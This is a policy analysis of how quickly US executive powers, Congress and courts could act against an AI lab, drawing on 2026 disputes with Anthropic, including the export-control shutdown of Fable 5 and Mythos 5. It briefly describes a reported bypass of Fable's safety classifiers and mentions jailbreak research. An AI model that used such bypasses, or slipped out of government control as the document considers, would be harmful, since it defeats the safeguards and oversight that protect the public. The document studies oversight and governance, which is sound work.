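The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry in the interests of national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the Act's main power to compel companies into two parts. The first lets the government put its orders ahead of those of other customers. Officials use this part regularly, including for software, and it could give them priority access to a lab's existing models. The second lets the president make a company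 accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, although it sounds almost unlimited.

The act no longer allows the government to requisition property, because Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The power was slow even when it existed. President Truman's lawyers considered it too cumbersome for the steel crisis of 1952, so he relied on his general constitutional authority instead. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that this authority was insufficient.

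A dispute in February 2026 showed how quickly officials can threaten a lab with the act. On Tuesday 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein explains that the government's legal position depended on what exactly it demanded:

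- If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that an unrestricted Claude was a product it did not offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the act slightly favours the government here.
- If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, it would look much more like a demand for a new product. It is unclear whether the act lets the government make a company produce something it does not normally make. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech.

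An order to stop AI research would be even harder to fit into the act, because the act is meant to get companies to supply things. Officials might stop the research indirectly, for example by placing priority orders with the lab's cloud provider for so much computing power that too little is left for the lab's experiments. They would need a plausible defence use for all that computing power, and a lab with its own data centres would be less vulnerable.

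Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because the act carries criminal penalties. It could then have asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. But by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and declared the company a supply-chain risk instead, Lawfare reported. Hegseth still allowed six months for the transition, during which Anthropic was to keep serving the military. Shutting down a lab quickly will be hard for a government that needs months to stop using its product.

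The threat of an order can matter more than the order itself. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who observes that having the authority is sometimes enough leverage. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) describes a disputed example. The *Washington Post* had reported that Hegseth and other officials considered using the act to press Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in November 2026. The Pentagon said that these discussions "never happened", but Trump said publicly that he had convinced the board, and Huang was back eleven days after resigning. If Trump's account is right, he helped decide who runs the leading supplier of AI chips without issuing an order.

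The act is also temporary. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority status, according to Haynes Boone's *defense production act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*, although they can arguably still place orders under some existing ones. The latest extension, available on GovInfo, lasts until 11 December 2026. If officials discovered a takeoff during another lapse, they might have to wait for Congress to renew the act before issuing new priority contracts.

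A bill to renew the act for five years would allow the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president can declare a national emergency with a signature, so this condition would delay him only slightly. However, he would have to give his reasons in public, where the lab would hear them.

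Emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which derives from the law Roosevelt used to close the banks. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents regularly use these powers to impose sanctions, and the orders often take effect the day they are signed.

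These powers could cut a lab off from foreign customers and investors, but they do not obviously cover an American company using its own model in its own offices with American staff and money. A president might argue that foreign spies were about to steal the model, which would at least be a foreign threat. A lab would have good reason to challenge a broad reading of the act, though, because the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same act.

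Export controls may be the quickest of the three to use against a single company. The Commerce Department can write to one firm and require a licence to export a particular product, effective when the letter arrives. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling two advanced AI chips to China without permission. The government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Since many AI researchers are foreign nationals, an order covering a lab's model could immediately bar much of its staff from working with it.

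However, the American staff could keep working and the model could keep running. None of the three powers clearly allows a president to stop a lab from using AI internally to improve its AI, which matters most during a takeoff. He could still give the order and leave the legal arguments until afterwards, as Truman did.

### The emergencies missing from the table

The table includes only cases that ended with an order, because when a government does nothing there is no order whose date can be recorded. It can help estimate how quickly governments act once they have decided to, but not how often they decide to. Hoover's refusal in 1933 appears only because Roosevelt took office in time to use the same power. If the inauguration had been a month later, the banking system might have collapsed while Hoover was still waiting for agreement.

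The Boeing 737 MAX is a more recent example of waiting. One crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States, had the power to ground the American fleet but instead ordered a change to the flight manual. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a proper fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

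The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash and 135 days after its first. The FAA was an expert regulator with clear legal authority and a wreck to examine, but it relied heavily on Boeing's own engineers to assess the aircraft. Officials dealing with an AI lab would have less expertise and probably no comparable physical evidence.

The Federal Reserve waited much longer to deal with reckless mortgage lending. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban abusive home loans, but it did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, when bad mortgages were already bringing down Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress thought the Trump administration was also slow to use the Defense Production Act in 2020 and urged it to move faster.

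The table also leaves out warnings that came to nothing. Officials hear many of these, and seizing a company each time would have done a lot of damage for no reason. Officials spent part of the long gaps between warning and order finding out whether the problem was real, so the delays were not all due to negligence. They would need to do the same with a lab.

The cases are also biased, more subtly, toward emergencies with triggers that nobody in government could claim to have missed. Depositors queued outside the banks, the steelworkers announced the hour of their strike, and the rating agencies published their downgrades. A model that starts to do a lab's research internally might produce no such event. The government could then spend the whole takeoff in the slow period between warning and trigger, without ever reaching the quick part of the process.

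### How a lab differs from a steel mill

A steel mill stays in one place, but a lab could keep copies of its model in several countries. Police who sealed one data centre could not be sure they had found every copy. However, the chips needed to run those copies are much harder to hide or duplicate. Unlike with a railway, the state could also take a copy for itself and leave the lab running.

Governments have usually managed without their own experts because the old managers stayed. That might fail at a lab whose leaders believed they were saving the world from a more careless rival, since they could resign or cooperate as slowly as possible. As in 1933, stopping the work would take less skill than running it, but it would be hard to check that it had stopped. From outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, so officials would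 need people inside who could tell the difference.

A lab's customers, perhaps including allied governments, would also suffer if officials switched off its models. Officials could restrict only internal research and let the public service continue, which would spare customers but make it easier for the lab to cheat. Foreign governments might retaliate, as China did over Nexperia, or invite the lab's researchers to relocate.

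Some differences between AI labs and the companies above would help the government. The leading American labs have no foreign parent company to appeal to, and their executives mostly live within reach of American courts and police. The labs' high market value is also a smaller obstacle than it seems, because in most of the cases above the government at first got what it wanted without buying the company, through voting rights, a veto over decisions or a ban. With a lab, the government would need to control only a few decisions, such as which models the lab trains and who can use them.

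In half of the cases in the table, the practical effect came within four days of the trigger, and in the rest it took 20 to 58 days. The executive would probably take about a month to act against a lab after senior officials understood what had happened. This estimate is within the slower range because the lab would be an unfamiliar target, the legal basis would be uncertain, and the table leaves out governments that hesitated. It could take only two days if officials had already drafted an export-control order and the president wanted to sign it. It could take six months or more if his advisers disagreed about whether the danger was real, or if he thought stopping the lab would give China the lead.

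## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic show?

These estimates came closest to a real test in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that spot risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked the safeguards against hacking, so only a small group of organisations that protect important software could use it, as Anthropic explained at the launch. Anyone who got past Fable's classifiers could in principle use the hacking abilities that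 Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer openly.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported finding a way past them. Commerce acted a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic launches both models. |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the flaw. |
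| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. |
| 5:21 p.m. | Commerce's letter arrives. |
| By about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide. |
| Sunday 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks. |
| Friday 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models. |
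| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public. |

Both models were still online after the 90-minute deadline that an Anthropic source described in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic complied only after it received the formal letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, and it did so in less than five hours. The two sides disagree about the hours before the deadline. An official told Axios that the administration had spent much of early Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials had given no earlier sign that they considered the export of Fable a security threat.

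### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Commerce used an *is-informed letter*, the kind of private notice it had sent Nvidia in 2022 about chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model anywhere abroad or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

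Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require licences when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

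The order applied inside the United States because of the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a company in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as exporting the design to France.

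Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because many foreigners use its models from inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no time to build one, so it suspended access for all users. The Commerce Department seems to have intended this. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

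### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that officials then acted "reluctantly". A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

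Officials had information beyond a single phone call. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted the administration, and a US official said the government ran its own tests. Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic ended the company's access soon after the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

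Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of code and fix any flaws. It said Fable had found a few minor, known weaknesses. Anthropic's later account added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

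Anthropic has the stronger case on the flaw itself. It relied on its own tests, but outside cybersecurity experts made the same point about other leading models in an open letter to the administration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

But officials could reasonably worry about what the next bypass would expose. Anthropic had said at the launch that Fable's safeguards probably could not stop every attack, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a *universal* jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Other models could share the small flaw that Amazon found and still be much less dangerous if their safeguards failed. An administration official made a similar argument, telling Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's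 level.

Anthropic eventually made a modest fix by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. A US official told Axios that government testers at CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected an earlier set of changes as inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with pulling the model.

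### Did the law allow it?

The main legal objection is that letting someone use Fable does not "release" its source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users type questions and get answers, but never see either. Commerce's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

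The military intelligence rule also fits badly, because it concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The letter did not say what military use it was meant to prevent. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the White House had turned to the fastest and least accountable tool it had only ten days after choosing a voluntary system for reviewing models.

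*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the authority at least plausible. The weights are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology, which export rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Those items include some tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such a tool could itself be controlled. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole, without identifying particular answers or the controlled items they would help to make.

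Commerce could also argue that access lets foreign rivals copy a model through *distillation*, which means training their own system on its answers. The essay is sceptical of this too. The deemed export rule exempts software in the form a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should trigger controls when the possibility of recovering source code does not.

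Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the government on the facts. It says the public record offers some support for Commerce's finding that foreign military intelligence might benefit from these models, given what they can reportedly do. But a danger from China or Russia does not by itself explain a ban on Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

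Legal doubts about the order did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic disputed it publicly but obeyed it the same evening. Those doubts would matter more if a lab refused to comply, or if the government needed the order to last for months.

### What the order left running

The order restricted who could receive the models. Its central sentence covers exports, transfers and foreign persons, and does not mention training, research or use by Americans. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transaction that the letter covered, all involving a foreign country or a foreign person.

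Under these terms, Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models, and the company could have kept training the models' successors. Anthropic didn't mention stopping either in its two statements on the order. It continued at least some work on Fable while the order was in force, training the new classifier and measuring how well it blocked Amazon's technique.

The exception was foreign employees, whom the order covered. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed its models, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). For the next four days, at least on paper, they could use Mythos 5, the version without hacking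 safeguards, but still needed a licence for the version with safeguards.

Anthropic therefore lost customers, revenue and some of its researchers' time to the order, but it kept the model and its computing power and could still use AI to improve AI. During a takeoff, a lab could lose all its customers for 18 days and still come out further ahead of its rivals. Under the middle takeoff estimate given earlier, a lab would make as much progress in those 18 days as it would in nearly two months at the recent pace.

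### Why the government was so quick

Commerce issued the order three days after the launch and about one day after Jassy's call to Bessent. That one-day gap is shorter than the shortest estimate above, two days. A month still seems a better central estimate for a lab's secret breakthrough, because several things made this case unusually easy.

Officials already knew the technology. Anthropic had released an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in April. It says it worked closely with the government for the ten weeks up to 30 June, which means officials had been dealing with the subject for more than seven weeks when the letter went out. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had also told them several times about the planned launch, and they had not objected. Measured from April, the case looks much like the older emergencies, in which a long period of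 growing concern was followed by a sudden trigger.

The trigger also came from outside the lab. Amazon could test Fable because Anthropic had released it, and Jassy could reach a cabinet secretary the same day.

The decision also took little time. Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, so nobody had to spend weeks persuading the president. Relations with Anthropic were already hostile, as the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year. Officials might have given a lab they liked another week to fix the flaw.

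Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey. It was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and it had said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. A lab about to secure a decisive advantage might care much less about investors and might expect the government to soon lose the power to punish it.

Because officials moved quickly, they also acted before they understood the problem well. They shut the models down in an evening, then spent 18 days working out with Anthropic how to make them safe enough to restore. Axios describes those 18 days as a crash course in AI safety that involved many agencies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard way to assess such risks and choose a proportionate response. Officials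 may be better prepared next time because they have done this once, but they may also be more hesitant, because the order angered allies and many security experts and may have been a response to a minor flaw.

### Could the same power reach an unreleased model?

If Anthropic had used Mythos 5 only for its own AI research instead of releasing it, a similar letter could have restricted some of that work, but probably not the most important part.

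| Activity | Could an export order stop it? |
|---|---|
| Releasing the model to the public | In practice yes, as in June, though the legal basis is disputed |
| Sending the weights to a data centre abroad | Yes; this is close to an ordinary export |
| Letting foreign staff handle the weights | Probably |
| Letting foreign staff put questions to the model | Perhaps; the legal dispute is the same as for customers |
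| Letting American staff use the model at home | No |
| Letting the AI do research on American chips | Apparently not |

The government's legal argument would be stronger against foreign researchers inside the lab than it was against Fable's customers. Some researchers have access to the weights, which customers never do, and giving someone that access probably counts as a release, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. Losing those researchers early in a takeoff could slow a lab badly. Later, the AI would be doing most of the research, and a restriction on foreign persons would not cover an AI system that an American company runs on American chips.

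Officials would also have to know about the model. The June letter named two products that Anthropic had announced, but an internal system may have no public name. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead set technical thresholds and control every model that exceeds them. Such a rule could cover a model officials had never heard of, but they would still need someone to tell them if a lab broke it.

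The June order may have made it easier for the government to see some models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and agreed to let them test the safeguards before a broad release. Lutnick kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

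All of this gives officials more control over models before release, but it also makes releasing a model riskier for the lab. A company that feared another sudden shutdown could keep its best system in-house for longer and use it to speed up its research without the risk of losing customers.

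## How fast do legislatures and courts act in emergencies?

A president who wanted a clear power to stop a lab's internal research could ask Congress for a new law, and the lab could ask a court to block any action he took under it. In emergencies, legislatures have passed laws in an afternoon, and courts have issued temporary orders within hours to preserve the status quo, then taken months to settle the dispute.

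### How quickly emergency laws pass

| Law | Trigger | Became law | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | 14 February 1933: Michigan closes its banks | 9 March 1933 | 23 |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force (US) | 11 September 2001: terrorist attacks | 18 September 2001 | 7 |
| Patriot Act, on surveillance (US) | 11 September 2001: terrorist attacks | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
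| Banking (Special Provisions) Act (UK) | 14 September 2007: customers queue to empty their accounts at Northern Rock, a mortgage bank | 21 February 2008 | 160 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, the bank rescue (US) | 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| CARES Act, on pandemic relief (US) | 13 March 2020: national emergency | 27 March 2020 | 14 |
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act (UK) | 27 March 2025: British Steel announces plans to close its blast furnaces | 12 April 2025 | 16 |

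The median is 18 days, and the legislatures used only part of that time. In 1933 the House of Representatives had a single copy of the banking bill, so most members only heard it read aloud. They passed it after about 40 minutes of debate. The Senate followed, and Roosevelt signed the bill the same evening. The law retroactively approved what he had done to the banks three days earlier.

The British steel law also took one day to pass. British Steel's Chinese owner had stopped buying enough raw material for the furnaces at Scunthorpe, and a blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart. Parliament returned from its Easter break on a Saturday and passed a law that let the owner keep its shares but allowed a minister to order the company to keep the furnaces running. If the company refused, he could send officials in, by force if necessary.

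Parliament caused little of the delay in nationalising Northern Rock. For five months the government lent the bank money and looked for a private buyer. The chancellor, Alistair Darling, gave up on a sale and announced nationalisation on Sunday 17 February, and the law was in force by Thursday. The same act let ministers take over a second bank, Bradford & Bingley, that September without a new law.

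Legislators could see the danger in all seven cases. In 2008 they could also see the consequences of refusing to act. The House voted down the bank rescue on 29 September, American share prices fell by about 7% that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

Governments also had most of the text of these laws ready, or at least the ideas. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, two Treasury officials wrote a plan for rescuing the banks. The Justice Department had asked for some of the Patriot Act's wiretapping powers years before the September 11 attacks. Hoover's officials helped prepare Roosevelt's banking bill.

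The executive wanted each of these laws, so legislators could accept or narrow its proposal instead of writing their own. They could also narrow a proposal quickly. The day after the September 11 attacks, the White House proposed a resolution that would have let the president use force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Within two days, Congress had limited the resolution to force against those responsible for the attacks and those who sheltered them.

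Legislators moved quickly partly because they left the hard decisions to others. The core of the 2001 resolution is about 60 words long and names no enemy. In 2008 Congress gave the Treasury $700 billion to buy bad mortgage investments, and within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would use much of the money to buy bank shares. The Patriot Act, which amended many existing laws in detail, took the longest of the five American statutes.

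Congress could treat AI the same way, with a short act letting a cabinet secretary halt training or internal use at any lab the secretary considered dangerous. Officials could draft it now and hold it until it was needed. A visible crisis would be less likely if the model never left the lab, and without one the president would have to persuade a majority of the House and, in practice, 60 senators that an emergency existed. The president could brief congressional leaders in secret, but the lab would learn of the plan as soon as the bill appeared.

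If a crisis were visible and the president sent Congress a draft bill, Congress would probably need two or three weeks to pass it. But these cases, like the executive orders, leave out the emergencies in which nobody acted.

### Two laws that took much longer

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 became law 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima, even though the bombing was highly visible, Congress had a draft bill and the president was asking for a law.

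War Department lawyers had drafted an atomic energy bill before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. President Truman asked Congress for legislation on 3 October, and the House received the bill that day. Its supporters hoped to pass it quickly, but scientists from the Manhattan Project objected that it gave the armed forces too much control over research. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Congress argued about the military's role until the following summer, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The new civilian commission took over at the end of that year, nearly 17 months after Hiroshima.

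Congress could take its time debating atomic energy because the Army already ran the bomb project. The state kept the laboratories, factories and bombs however long the debate lasted. During a similar debate about a private lab, the lab would remain in charge of its own AI. The atomic energy debate was also about who in government should hold the power, a question that would surely come up again with superintelligence.

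The final act gave the government ownership of nearly all material that could be used to make a nuclear bomb. It also created a category of secret called *restricted data*, which covers information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out alone. Under a similar law, the government would effectively control an AI lab even if the lab remained privately owned.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major technology law takes when nobody treats it as an emergency.

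| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the act. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force. |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties. |

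The whole process took five years and three months. Half of that came after the negotiators had agreed, because the act gave companies and regulators time to prepare. The technology also changed while the law was being written. The 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so negotiators had to add them.

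The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, tell a company to withdraw it from the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. But these powers mostly concern models that a company puts on that market, so they may well not apply to a system that a lab in California uses only for its own research.

At this pace, a bill to supervise automated AI research introduced on the first day of a twelve-month takeoff would become enforceable more than four years after the takeoff ended. That doesn't mean Europe needs five years for everything, since deliberate lawmaking is slow for good reasons.

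### Three kinds of court order

Judges can act before they have decided who is right. A *temporary restraining order* briefly keeps things as they are until the court can hold a proper hearing, and a judge sometimes issues one before hearing from the other side. A *preliminary injunction* requires or forbids an action until the judge decides the case. A *stay* suspends an order or ruling while a court reviews it.

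In a dispute over a fast-moving technology, these interim orders could easily matter more than the final judgment.

### The steel mills in 1952

Truman announced the seizure of the steel mills on the evening of 8 April 1952, and the companies' lawyers were at a judge's house that night. The next day another judge refused them a restraining order. Judge David Pine ruled the seizure illegal and issued a preliminary injunction on 29 April, three weeks after the announcement.

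The injunction lasted about a day. Steelworkers walked out as soon as they heard of it, and on 30 April the appeals court stayed the injunction by five votes to four. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, before the appeals court had decided it, and heard arguments on 12 and 13 May. It ruled against Truman on 2 June, and he gave the mills back the same day.

The companies won in 55 days, which is very quick for a constitutional case, but Truman held the mills for nearly all of that time. If he had needed them for only seven weeks, his illegal order would have achieved its purpose. A president who wanted to interrupt an AI takeoff might not need control for much longer than that.

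### Two attempts to stop publication

Companies brought the steel case to stop the government, but in two famous cases from the 1970s the government itself went to court to stop private publishers, because no official could order a newspaper or magazine not to publish.

On 13 June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. The government went to court on 15 June and got a restraining order that day. Four days later the same judge refused a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court kept the restraint in place. The Supreme Court heard the case on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers on 30 June, 15 days after the government sued.

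While a court order barred the *Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, other newspapers obtained copies and printed them. The government sued the *Washington Post* too, but more newspapers began publishing faster than it could stop them. A court order against one lab would likewise do little about copies of its model that someone had already taken. But a lab that hoped to keep its lead would have good reason to guard its model, whereas the source of the Pentagon Papers wanted as many people as possible to read them.

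*United States v. Progressive* dealt more directly with dangerous technology. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government argued that the article contained restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act. Judge Robert Warren issued a restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

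Cabinet members swore that the article would help other countries build the bomb, while scientists on the magazine's side swore that the physics was already public. Warren decided that wrongly blocking the article would be the lesser mistake, because it would restrict free speech, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on Warren's reasoning. His orders had held back the article for six months.

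A judge who took an AI takeoff as seriously could stop a lab on the same grounds, but would need a law to apply. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government seek an injunction against anyone about to reveal restricted data, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI research.

### The lawsuits over Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 led to the first major test of how courts treat a government's move against a leading AI lab. After the company refused to drop its limits on military use, the administration declared it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security. No other American company has received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

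The administration relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. It challenged one designation, made under an older military procurement law, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and another, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the designation. |
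| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco. |
| 26 March | Lin grants a preliminary injunction but suspends it for seven days. |
| 2 April | The injunction takes effect, and the government appeals. |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to stay the other designation. |
| 19 May | The D.C. Circuit hears the case. |
| 27 August | Lin gives final judgment for Anthropic. |
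| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |

Anthropic asked Lin for a temporary restraining order. She held a 21-minute video conference the next day and scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for two weeks later. She granted the injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, finding it highly likely that the government had punished the company for its public statements and denied it due process. Judge Warren also took 17 days between his two orders in 1979, and the steel companies waited 20 days.

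The D.C. Circuit considered much the same events on 8 April and left the designation it was reviewing in force. The law firm Jones Walker says the court did not consider whether the designation was legal, because Anthropic had failed to show that the balance of harm was in its favour. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtained vital AI during a war. They agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they expedited the case.

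The court heard arguments within six weeks but then took more than four months to decide. The Supreme Court had decided the steel case 20 days after its last hearing and the Pentagon Papers case four days after.

### How both sides could win

The final rulings differ largely because the two laws do. The law Lin applied defines a supply-chain risk as something an "adversary" might do, such as sabotage, and she found no such risk. The 2018 act covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this to Anthropic because the company had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced contract terms officials disliked.

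The courts also disagreed about whether the government had to give Anthropic a hearing before acting. Lin held that it did, but the D.C. Circuit held that a hearing afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. If the D.C. Circuit's view prevails, officials who claim urgency could act against a lab without warning and hold the hearing later, as happened in most of the emergency seizures described earlier.

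Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once. Anthropic had to defeat both designations to be free of them, and it defeated one. The government would have the same advantage against any lab, because officials can base an order on export rules, procurement law and emergency powers at once, and each ground that survives leaves the lab with another case to fight.

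The Pentagon also got much of what it wanted before either court had finished. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the department free to move to other suppliers. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its switch away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

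Lin's injunction still protected Anthropic from the most dangerous part of the administration's plan. Hegseth's February directive had barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the American military from commercial activity with the company. Read literally, the ban would include the largest cloud companies, which also work for the armed forces, so it could have interrupted Anthropic's research. The injunction blocked the directive 34 days after Hegseth issued it. The designation that survived in Washington is narrower, covering the Pentagon's own systems and the work that contractors do for it.

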